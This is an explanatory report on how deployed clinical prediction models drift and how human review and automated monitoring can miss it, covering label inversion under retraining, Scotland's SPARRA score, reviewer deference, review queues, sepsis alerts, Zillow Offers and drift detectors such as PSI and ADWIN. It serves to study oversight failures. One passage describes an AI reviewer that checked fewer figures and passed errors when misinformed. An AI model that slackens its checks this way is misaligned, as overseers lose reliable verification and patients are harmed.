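The cancer center is in the first row, and the hospital's ward is in the last if nobody there received early treatment before the model was introduced. The ward model's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.79 because treatment made the high-risk patients more like everyone else. If the hospital had dropped the model because of this and stopped the early treatment, 20 more patients in every thousand would have deteriorated.

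In numerical experiments, Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose AUROC stayed steady or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. These models appeared under ordinary conditions, without extreme treatment effects. High accuracy before deployment did not prevent harm, because the harm depends on how the treatment policy changes.

Under a second theorem, if a model is well calibrated on the historical data and stays so after doctors start using it, then they either treat each group of patients as before or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. In this setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after has not changed patients' outcomes. But a model that stays calibrated from its second year of use to its third may still have been useful, because doctors could have made beneficial changes in treatment earlier.

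The table is hard to apply at a real hospital, where doctors have usually treated some patients and not others. A change in record-keeping can also shift the AUROC without affecting anyone's health. Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend the table for judging models that hospitals have introduced without a proper test. For new models, they recommend a trial that gives the predictions to randomly selected caregivers.

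### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Retraining is a common remedy for a loss of accuracy, but it can make the model worse if successful treatment caused the loss. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call the basic mechanism label inversion. For example, a patient shows signs of approaching death, the model raises an alarm, and doctors save the patient. The record now pairs dangerous signs with survival, and a model trained on enough such records will underestimate the danger of those signs.

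The researchers simulated this with records of intensive-care patients in Boston, divided into ten periods. They trained a model to predict death on one period and applied it to the next. For some patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if doctors had saved them. Then they retrained the model, set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process. When only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths were changed, specificity (the share of survivors whom the model did not flag) was 27% after one retraining, compared with 44% for a model whose predictions had not affected any patients. AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

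These losses are surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and label inversion may not explain all of them. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients predicted to survive, so 1% of those correctly predicted to survive died instead. Such deaths are hard to predict, and a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must flag many more survivors as a result. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity was 60% when the model had no effect, 48% when doctors prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and 41% when they prevented 50%. The description of a model with no real-world impact suggests that the 60% figure excludes neglect. If so, neglect probably accounts for part of the drop to 48%. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect.

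The final version of the study appeared in a medical journal in 2023. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models in that version lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining. A model can also spoil the data for other models, including ones a hospital has not built yet. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, which sometimes leads to death. They prevented some injuries and therefore some deaths, and a new model trained on these records to predict death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

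The closest thing to field evidence comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians called 36 alerts expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. The researchers then simulated retraining under a range of conditions. The simulation closest to CHARTwatch's actual performance assumed that 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome.

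Under those conditions, each retraining lowered the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. This is much milder than Vaid and colleagues' result, even though the assumed share of prevented outcomes was twice as high. Colacci and colleagues varied how often alerts helped patients, how many cases the model caught, the type of model and how often it was retrained. They did not list neglect among the conditions, which may explain some of the difference. Only the alerts and the clinicians' responses came from the hospital, so the study does not show what happened to a retrained model in use.

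The amount of damage seems to depend on how clinicians respond to the alerts. Clinicians who come to distrust the alerts will act on fewer of them and prevent fewer outcomes, so the new records will be closer to those of untreated patients. A model retrained then would estimate a higher risk for the same patients than one retrained while everyone was responding to the alerts.

One proposed remedy is to leave the affected patients out of the training data. Colacci and colleagues tried removing every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. But on the hospital's ward, this would remove 80 of the 100 flagged patients, and the remaining 20 would all be patients who deteriorated. A model trained on those records might still rank patients well, but it would greatly overestimate the risk of patients like those flagged. Removing every patient whose treatment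 changed because of the model avoids this error, but it discards many of the high-risk cases that are most useful for training and requires a record of which predictions staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start keeping this record immediately. They also found that neither removing these patients nor adding an input that marks them fully restored performance.

### Scotland's emergency admission score

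Public health officials in Scotland faced this problem at national scale. The SPARRA score estimates each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. The health service introduced version 3 in 2012 and calculates it every month for almost the whole population. General practitioners (GPs) can look up a patient's score and arrange extra care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). GPs could see version 3 scores throughout those years.

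Suppose that patients with a certain combination of illnesses have a 40% risk of admission under ordinary care.

1. Version 3, trained before most GPs had a score to act on, estimates their risk at 40%.
2. GPs see the score and arrange closer follow-up, which lowers the rate of admissions to 20%.
3. Version 4 learns from these records and estimates the risk at 20%.
4. If version 4 simply replaces version 3, GPs see a moderate score and stop the extra follow-up. The risk goes back up to 40%.

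An earlier paper, *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021), explains the problem in general terms. When doctors act on an existing score, it adds a second causal path from a patient's characteristics to the outcome. The new model learns the combined effect of both paths, so its estimates are wrong once the old score is no longer used.

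In principle, GPs could act on version 3 first and then consult version 4 for the remaining risk. Liley, Bohner and colleagues considered this impractical and proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores. The patients in the example would keep their score of 40%. The researchers found that this slightly reduced discrimination and calibration, which they considered acceptable to avoid underestimating anyone's risk. But the higher score can't reflect real improvement. If a new drug had halved these patients' risk since 2012, GPs would still see 40%.

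The same problem complicates the evidence that version 4 is better. In tests, the 50,000 people version 4 ranked highest included about 4,000 more who had an emergency admission or died than the 50,000 version 3 ranked highest. Version 4 was also better calibrated where the two scores differed substantially. However, the tests used records from years when GPs could act on version 3. When they prevented an admission, version 3 appeared to have overestimated the risk, and version 4 had learned the lower rate. Part of the improvement could therefore come from GPs acting successfully on version 3, although version 4 also used more detailed data and more flexible methods.

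Nobody knows how large this effect is in Scotland. It may be negligible if GPs rarely act on the scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues argue that the hazard is real, but they did not measure it. Nearly all GPs have access to version 3, so the researchers could not observe how the health service performs without it.

### Labels from reviewers who defer to the model

In all these cases, the recorded outcome is correct, because the patient really did stay out of the hospital. Deferring to a model creates a different problem, in which the record is wrong. Vaid and colleagues describe diagnostic models as immune to label inversion, since treatment cannot change what a patient already had. This immunity protects the pneumonia model only if whoever records the diagnosis has not relied on the model.

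Suppose the hospital uses the radiologists' verdicts as the correct answers, both to measure the model's accuracy and to retrain it. The model makes 100 errors per 1,000 X-rays, and the radiologists' only mistakes are the model errors they fail to catch. If they catch 76% of the errors, they disagree with the model 76 times, so its measured accuracy is 92.4%, although its true accuracy is 90%. If they start looking at the model's score first and catch only 40%, the measured accuracy rises to 96%, and the number of wrong labels in the training data rises from 24 to 60.

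These wrong labels do more damage than the same number of random errors would, because random errors partly cancel out. Uncaught model errors tend to concentrate on the same kinds of images and err in the same direction, so retraining reinforces them. For example, a model might flag every X-ray in a borderline group where only 60% of patients have pneumonia. If radiologists defer to it and record pneumonia every time, the next version learns that such images always mean pneumonia. It may then start flagging slightly less suspicious images, and if the radiologists accept those flags too, the group of images labeled as pneumonia grows with every update.

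*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in a simulation with intensive-care data. When clinicians fully adopted the model's predictions, its false positive rate grew with each update. Full adoption is an extreme assumption, and the size of the effect depended on how much clinicians trusted the model. A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), warns that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it.

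*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines a more general case, in which a model's outputs gradually replace human annotations in its training data. Retraining can make such a model both more useful and more biased. The bias stays within limits if the model remains consistently calibrated, and experiments with images and text showed that models whose outputs resemble random samples are more stable. A model of that kind would label 60% of the borderline X-rays as pneumonia, leaving the overall proportion unchanged. A radiologist can't usefully make a diagnosis at random, so the hospital needs labels that don't depend on the score. Reading the weekly sample of 100 X-rays without the score would supply about 5,200 labels a year, which is plenty for checking the model but may be too few for retraining it.

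## How the two drifts compound and hide each other

Suppose a hospital logs every correction its radiologists make to a model's output. If the model gets worse while the radiologists check less carefully, the number of corrections can stay the same while far more errors reach patients, because the first change should raise the number and the second should lower it. The evidence for this is mostly arithmetic and queueing theory, but a sepsis model during the pandemic and Zillow's house-buying business show parts of the process in real organizations.

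### The same corrections, six times the escaped errors

Let e be the model's error rate and c the share of its errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers then correct the model in a fraction ec of all cases and miss its errors in a fraction e(1 − c). Suppose the hospital handles 10,000 cases a year.

| | e | c | Model errors | Corrected | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 2% | 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
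| Only the model changes | 3% | 90% | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Only the practice changes | 2% | 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Both change | 3% | 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 |

A manager would probably investigate a rise in corrections to 270 or a fall to 120. When both drifts happen together, the log still contains 180 corrections, but six times as many errors escape. The model's accuracy as measured against the radiologists' verdicts also stays at 98.2%, although its true accuracy has fallen from 98% to 97%.

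The two drifts would offset each other exactly only by coincidence, but a rough offset is enough to hide them. A yearly count of caught errors that averages 180 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13, so anything from 153 to 207 would look ordinary. If the model makes 300 errors, any catch rate between 51% and 69% produces a count in that range, and between 93 and 147 errors go uncaught.

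To see where the 100 extra escaped errors come from, write Δ for a change and mark the starting values with a zero:

Δ[e(1 − c)] = (e₀ + Δe)(1 − c₀ − Δc) − e₀(1 − c₀) = Δe(1 − c₀) − e₀Δc − ΔeΔc

Here Δe is +0.01 and Δc is −0.30, which gives three terms:

- Δe(1 − c₀) is 0.001, or 10 errors. These are new model errors that would have escaped even the original standard of review.
- −e₀Δc is 0.006, or 60 errors. The model always made this many, but reviewers used to catch them.
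- −ΔeΔc is 0.003, or 30 errors. They escape only because both the model and the reviews got worse.

The number of corrections changes by c₀Δe + e₀Δc + ΔeΔc, which is 90 − 60 − 30, or zero. The joint term therefore adds 30 escaped errors and removes 30 corrections that might have alerted someone.

Those 30 errors would appear even if the two drifts were unrelated, so they don't show that one caused the other. The model's decline multiplies escaped errors by 1.5 and the weaker review multiplies them by 4, which together account for the full sixfold increase. The joint errors do complicate repairs. Restoring the model alone would prevent 40 errors, and restoring the reviews alone would prevent 90. These figures add up to more than 100 because both include the 30 joint errors.

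A catch rate of 90% may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. At a catch rate of 30%, a one-point rise in the model's error rate lets through 70 more errors per 10,000 cases, compared with 10 more at 90%.

### When people and models fail on the same cases

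The formula still holds if radiologists and the model tend to misread the same images, because c is the share of the model's errors that radiologists catch. But a hospital can then no longer work out c from its radiologists' overall accuracy.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical audit in which clinicians working alone are wrong on 9.5% of cases and a model is wrong on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, and clinicians would be right on 90.5% of the cases the model gets wrong. In the example, both are wrong on 1.5% of cases, so clinicians are right on only 80% of the cases the model gets wrong. They would therefore miss about twice as many of the model's errors as they would if the errors were independent.

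Overlap like this is common because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance. They also cite a mammogram study in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. A model may also depend on what clinicians already suspect. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a proprietary sepsis model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. Such a model helps least with patients the staff have also missed.

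Using a second AI model as the reviewer may make the overlap worse. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family share training data and blind spots, so together they miss nearly as many errors as one does alone. If each misses 10%, the pair would miss nearly 10%, not the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Human reviewers probably complement a model better. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 medical case descriptions in which physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' did from one another.

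The overlap can also grow after approval. In a randomized trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians who saw incorrect AI recommendations were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in AI. A model's answers can also shift toward the clinician's. In an analysis of 58 cases from another trial, a model included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first.

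Amoei and colleagues call the loss of independence "complementarity drift". It can happen because the model's errors shift to cases that clinicians find hard, or because clinicians learn to defer to the model. They recommend tracking how often the model and the clinician are both wrong, which is essentially the escaped-error rate e(1 − c). The proposal is conceptual, and they have not measured this drift in a working hospital.

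A harder mix of cases can lower the catch rate, as the vendor's update to the pneumonia model did, even if people work the same way as before. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary images and 10% of hard ones, and radiologists catch 90% of its errors on ordinary images and 50% on hard ones. If the share of hard images rises from 10% to 30%, the overall catch rate falls from about 69% to 58%.

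| Per 10,000 images | 10% hard | 30% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 190 | 370 |
| Corrected | 131 | 213 |
| Escaped | 59 | 157 |
| Catch rate | 69% | 58% |

The formula would attribute 42 of the 98 extra escaped errors wholly or partly to the lower catch rate. This is an arithmetic breakdown and doesn't establish who or what caused the change.

### How drift fills the review queue

One drift can also cause the other. A model that becomes less reliable usually creates more work for its reviewers, and reviewers with more work have less time for each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes the backlog of a review team with a simple equation:

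next backlog = max(0, backlog + new work − capacity)

Suppose the radiologists can carefully review 100 flagged X-rays a day and usually receive 90. New scanner software raises the number to 120 for ten working days. The backlog grows by 20 a day until it reaches 200, which is two days of work. After the vendor fixes the software, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a day, so it takes another 20 working days to clear. The radiologists could avoid the backlog by spending a sixth less time on each X-ray, but then nobody looking at the queue would see a problem.

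The department could also send fewer cases for review. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) work out the best way to do this when a model's reliability changes over time. The state of their system consists of the number of cases waiting or under review, q, and the reliability regime, θ, which switches at random between normal operation and one or more levels of drift. Each new case has a risk score, s, that reflects how uncertain the model is. A manager either accepts the model's decision or escalates the case to a person.

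Accepting the decision has an expected cost A(s, θ), which increases with the score and with drift. Escalating costs a fixed fee k plus W(q, θ), the extra long-run cost of making the queue one case longer. The manager should escalate if

A(s, θ) ≥ k + W(q, θ)

Because A increases with s, this amounts to a threshold. People review every case whose score is at or above T(q, θ), and the model decides the rest. Wang and Rachev prove two results about how the best threshold moves:

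- **It rises as the queue grows.** Adding a case to a long queue delays many others, so only riskier cases are worth escalating.
- **It falls during drift, under an extra assumption.** Drift makes the model's decisions more dangerous, which favors more review. It also means that more cases will need review soon, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and favors less review. The result holds if the first effect is at least as strong as the second, which Wang and Rachev consider typical where errors cost far more than delays.

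Drift therefore sends more cases to reviewers at first, but the resulting backlog then pushes the threshold for review back up. A case that would have gone to a radiologist on a quiet day may then go through unreviewed, even though the model is still unreliable.

Reviewer capacity also limits what any threshold can achieve. If the organization sets a maximum for the expected harm from the model's unreviewed errors, people must review at least a certain number of cases in each regime. If the long-run average of that minimum is below the reviewers' capacity, some policy is both safe and stable. If it is above capacity, either the queue grows without end or the organization breaks its own safety rule. For example, suppose a hospital must review 80 cases a day normally and 140 during drift, and has capacity for 100. It can be both safe and stable only if drift is present less than a third of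 the time, and even then the backlog grows by 40 cases on each day of drift. If drift were present more often, the hospital would probably relax its safety standard, perhaps without anyone formally deciding to, because it could not let patients wait forever.

The model is theoretical and assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, that managers recognize drift immediately and that reviews have no effect on the drift. Wang and Rachev also simulated a content-moderation service. The severe-error rate was 2.5% under the best policy, 4.7% under a policy that tracked the queue but not the drift, and 40.9% under a fixed threshold. The fixed threshold is a weak comparison, because its average queue of 0.22 tasks implies that people reviewed fewer than 3% of tasks. The paper also gives the capacity of five reviewers, each handling 1.2 tasks a minute, as 7.5 instead of 6, so the exact figures deserve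 little weight.

*Queue & AI* (2026) adds a link between congestion and review that Wang and Rachev leave out. In its model, congestion makes people's attention more valuable, so the best response is generally to leave more drafts unreviewed and spend less time on each draft that is reviewed. The same workload can also have several equilibria, some with more congestion and less review than others. The paper does not model how an organization would move from one equilibrium to another.

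With this link, the two drifts can form a loop:

1. The model becomes less reliable and sends more cases to reviewers.
2. The queue grows.
3. Reviewers spend less time on each case and catch a smaller share of errors.
4. They record some of the model's errors as correct answers.
5. The hospital retrains the model on those records, and the new version repeats the errors.

The third step is consistent with the measured decline in programmers' review effort, but their review queues also grew, and that study could not establish the cause. The last two steps have appeared in simulations. None of these studies followed the whole loop in a single organization.

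### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

The first two steps resemble what happened with sepsis alerts in American hospitals in spring 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted the alerts that the Epic Sepsis Model would have produced across four health systems at a fixed threshold. The table shows daily figures for the four systems combined, with weeks numbered from each system's first COVID-19 case.

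| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In week 1, the share of patients with an alert was already rising, but the hospitals had fewer patients, so the number of alerts hardly changed. Anyone who watched only the daily count would have seen nothing unusual until the following week.

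Part of the change came from the hospitals' own decision to cancel elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered one, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise, and the 43% increase in the number of alerts between weeks −3 and 3, must have come from patients who were sicker or different in other ways.

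The pause at the University of Michigan's health system came three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. Karandeep Singh, who led the health system's clinical intelligence committee and worked on the 24-hospital study, said that nurses had reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable" and that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

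The study did not measure the model's accuracy or how carefully nurses handled the alerts. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the patients were very ill, although hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis. The case therefore shows that a change in patients can overload the people who respond to a model, but it doesn't show that their catch rate fell. It also doesn't show whether pausing the alerts helped patients, because the pause stopped useful alerts too.

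The patients changed within weeks, and the canceled operations and the pause were deliberate decisions, so none of this was gradual drift. If the same increase had taken three years, the nurses might have adapted by quietly ignoring more of the alerts.

### Zillow Offers

At Zillow Offers, forecasting errors and weaker human checks reportedly coincided, although most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit and journalists. The company bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. It normally began pricing a home with the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of the home's current value. Pricing experts adjusted the estimate, and other models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.

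In the court's summary in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (W.D. Wash. 2022), investors alleged that in February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, without a pricing expert. They also alleged that Zillow started Project Ketchup that spring, after missing its purchase targets, and that the project added automatic increases to the prices that the algorithm and analysts had reached.

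In the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), a former analyst recalled being able to change other values in the pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on. By this account, the add-on applied to about 10% of offers at first, almost half by summer and 90% by September. It started at around $10,000 per home and reached as much as $100,000. When analysts complained that the prices were too high, the machine-learning team insisted the system was working properly.

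Zillow's purchases rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow sold only 3,032 homes that third quarter. On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced it would close the business. It wrote down its inventory by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Chief executive Rich Barton said the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

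Early in the year, the forecasts had been wrong in the other direction. According to the complaint, the market was rising faster than the models predicted, so the company's offers were too low. An add-on could partly correct that error at first but make the opposite error worse later. In this invented example, the home eventually sells for $400,000 and the company adds 7% in both periods.

| | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
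|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | $380,000 | $412,000 |
| Offer with the add-on | $406,600 | $440,840 |
| Overpayment | $6,600 | $40,840 |

In the second period, $12,000 of the overpayment comes from the forecast, $28,000 from the add-on and $840 from the interaction between them. But someone looking only at the number of purchases could not have told whether the model had improved or the offers had become more generous. In its 2024 order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.*, the court noted that Zillow attributed its growth to better pricing models and consumer demand.

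The same order describes allegations that Zillow cut contractors' pay, that contractors then declined jobs, and that unrenovated homes piled up. This may also have made forecasting harder, because the longer a home waits for renovation, the further ahead the company has to predict its price. Zillow confirmed the backlog but blamed shortages of labor and supplies.

Accounts of the main cause also differ. Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021) relays an employee's claim that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. Employees quoted by Business Insider, and then in the complaint, blamed overeager managers more than the algorithm or the market. Fortune (2021) describes a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 of Zillow's homes. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied that the homes had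 risen in price by 27% a year since their previous sales, compared with a citywide average of 6%. This suggests that Zillow overpaid, but the previous owners could have improved the homes before selling them.

The add-on may not have been purely a change in practice. The former analyst believed that it reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, but could not give a specific reason. If so, part of what looks like managers overriding the model was a change in the model. Another former employee, however, said that Zillow had raised its offers without adjusting its algorithms.

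The allegations have not gone to trial. The court had to assume they were true when it let most of the case proceed in 2022. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

If the employees' accounts are accurate, the add-on spread gradually, but managers introduced it deliberately and discussed it openly, which makes it more a strategy than practical drift. It still moved the company away from the practice that had produced its evidence of accuracy. In February 2021, Zillow's chief analytics officer had said that when owners declined an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. That comparison predated the add-ons, so it could not show whether offers that included them were accurate.

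### When one change offsets the other

The two changes can also cancel out in their effect on patients. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 60% while the model's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the number of escaped errors in the 10,000 cases stays at 20. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, only 8 errors escape, so patients are safer even though radiologists check less well. The log isn't enough to establish this either, because it would contain 30 corrections whether the model made 50 errors and radiologists missed 20, or the model still made 200 and they missed 170.

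Careful staff can likewise make up for a declining model. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, staff who catch 93.3% of the errors keep the number that escape at 20. Corrections then rise to 280, which gives managers a chance to notice the decline before it does harm.

A second way to find errors also helps. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates US food-assistance programs in which AI flags possible payment errors and staff correct them. At the starting values, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and staff correct 80% of those. When the AI's share fell to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if they also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the staff's share fell to 60% instead, the numbers were 17 and 24. Ordinary review could catch errors that the AI had missed, but not failed corrections,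 because flagged cases got no further review. The simulation changed only one share at a time. If staff review only flagged cases, they correct 64% of detectable errors at the starting values, 48% if either share falls to 60%, and 36% if both do.

How fully people compensate depends on whether they know that the model has changed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of an escaped error. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is present, L the cost of an escaped error and R the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the model's error rate is above

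e* = κ / (L − R)

Above that point, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks just long enough to keep escaped errors at e*. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, L is 600 and R is 10, so e* is 0.85%. The table applies these values to 10,000 cases.

| True error rate | Rate the reviewer believes | Minutes of checking per case | Corrected | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 | 115 | 85 |
| 3% | 3% | 6.3 | 215 | 85 |
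| 3% | 2% | 4.3 | 173 | 127 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.8 | 46 | 254 |

The informed reviewer keeps the decline from letting more errors through, but this takes about 340 more hours of checking, which a department with a full queue may not have. A reviewer who hasn't noticed the decline lets through 50% more errors, and one whose trust has grown while the model got worse lets through three times as many. If the model improves, an informed reviewer spends less time checking, so just as many errors escape until the model's error rate falls below 0.85%.

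The exact figures depend on the assumption that reviewers find errors at a steady rate. Other assumptions change how much an informed reviewer compensates, but overtrust never makes the work slower or more accurate. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI. When told that the writer's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment did not involve human reviewers, who might notice the errors and stop believing what they had been told.

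## What model monitoring misses

Reviewers can compensate for a declining model only if they know it is declining. Model monitoring, the automated tracking of a deployed model's inputs, outputs and accuracy, is meant to alert them. It catches many failures that people would overlook, but its readings can stay normal while more errors reach patients. Simple arithmetic explains these gaps, and several surveys describe how organizations monitor their models, but there is hardly any direct evidence on how often monitoring misses both drifts at once.

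### From logged inputs to retraining

Suppose the hospital monitors its ward model, which estimates which patients will need intensive care. A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. **Logging.** The software stores each patient's inputs and score.
2. **Reference window.** The data team chooses a period to compare new data with, such as the training period or last month.
3. **Distance measure.** A program calculates how far the current inputs or scores differ from those in the reference window.
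4. **Alert threshold.** If the distance exceeds a set value, the program alerts the team.
5. **Delayed labels.** Days or weeks later, the hospital learns which patients needed intensive care, and the program compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy at validation.
6. **Retraining.** If accuracy has fallen too far, the team retrains the model on recent data.

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, express the fourth and fifth steps as two tests:

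distance(reference, current) > ε

current accuracy < validation accuracy − d

The first test can run immediately because it needs no labels. The second measures what the hospital cares about but has to wait for outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software mostly handles detection and alerts. People still do much of the work of choosing measures and thresholds and finding out what an alert means.

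Each kind of signal is good at catching something:

| Signal | What it requires | A change it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Service metrics (errors, response times) | System logs | The link to the scanners fails overnight |
| Input checks (missing values, codes, ranges) | A list of rules | A new record system changes the code for heart rate |
| Distance between inputs | A reference window | A clinic starts forwarding its X-rays |
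| Distance between outputs | A reference window | A vendor's update doubles the number of flags |
| Accuracy | Correct labels | The hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia |

Some of these checks are easy to run and very effective. When Beth Israel Deaconess changed its record system, a count of missing heart rates would have exposed the problem on the first day. In Kopanitsa's four clinical systems, missing and delayed inputs were visible immediately, while calibration usually declined before AUROC did.

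### A reference that moves

One widely used distance measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input's values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of current cases in bin i, and bᵢ is the share of reference cases in the same bin. The index is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the input is stable and a value above 0.25 means it has changed a great deal.

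Suppose one of the ward model's inputs records whether a patient's latest blood pressure reading is more than two hours old. At first this is true of 50% of patients. The ward has too few nurses, and they increasingly put off charting, so the share rises by two percentage points a month until it reaches 70%.

| Month | Share of old readings | PSI against previous month | PSI against original month |
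|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.002 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.002 | 0.169 |

The monitor passes 0.1 in month 8 if it compares each month with the original month, but it never comes close if it compares each month with the previous one. For a yes/no input, the index equals the change in the share multiplied by the change in its log-odds. Spreading a change over ten equal steps makes both factors about ten times smaller, so each step scores about a hundredth of what the whole change would score at once. If the ward has 1,000 patients a month, chance alone would produce an average score of about 0.002, so these steps look like noise.

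With 100,000 patients a month, a significance test would detect every two-point step, but it would also flag many differences too small to matter. Naveed and colleagues' review lists this oversensitivity at large scale among the unsolved problems of drift detection.

People who judge each departure from a procedure against the last one make the same mistake as the monitor with the moving reference. At Alaska Airlines, no recorded extension of the greasing interval after 1985 exceeded about 60%, and nobody ever had to approve a sevenfold increase, but the final interval was more than seven times the manufacturer's recommendation. In the invented ward example, a single change in practice could escape both the people and the software, because a nurse who charts slightly later than last month sees nothing unusual and a monitor that compares the same two months raises no alarm.

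The software's error is easier to undo. If the hospital has kept its logs, the data team can compare the current month with the original one in minutes, but the nurses probably have no similar record of how promptly they used to chart.

A fixed reference also causes problems, because it raises alarms every winter, when more patients have pneumonia, and every month after the hospital buys a new scanner, so the team learns to ignore the alarms. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes the seasonal alarms and would still give a score of 0.169 in month 10, but would miss a change spread over many years. A team can also keep the original reference to detect slow changes and a recent one to detect sudden changes, and replace the original only after someone has checked the model's accuracy on the new data.

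Retraining can change the baseline without anyone deciding to. If the team retrains the ward model in month 10 and uses the new training data as the baseline, 70% becomes the normal share of old readings. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) found that drift alerts often trigger retraining automatically. With automatic retraining, the hospital might adapt its model to late charting before anyone asks why the nurses are charting late.

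### A detector that chooses its own window

Sequential detectors examine data as they arrive, so the team does not have to choose a reference window in advance. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced one called ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values, which grows as long as nothing changes. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compares their averages. It reports a change if, for any split,

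|older average − newer average| ≥ √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m)

Here n is the number of values in the window, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The value of m is 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the two parts. A small difference can therefore count as a change only when both parts are large.

Suppose the ward has 1,000 patients a month and the team sets δ to 0.002. When the share of old readings reaches 62%, the window covers seven months. The share averages 52% over the first three months and 59% over the last four. This 7-point difference just exceeds the threshold of 6.9, so ADWIN would raise an alarm around month 6, two months before the index passes 0.1.

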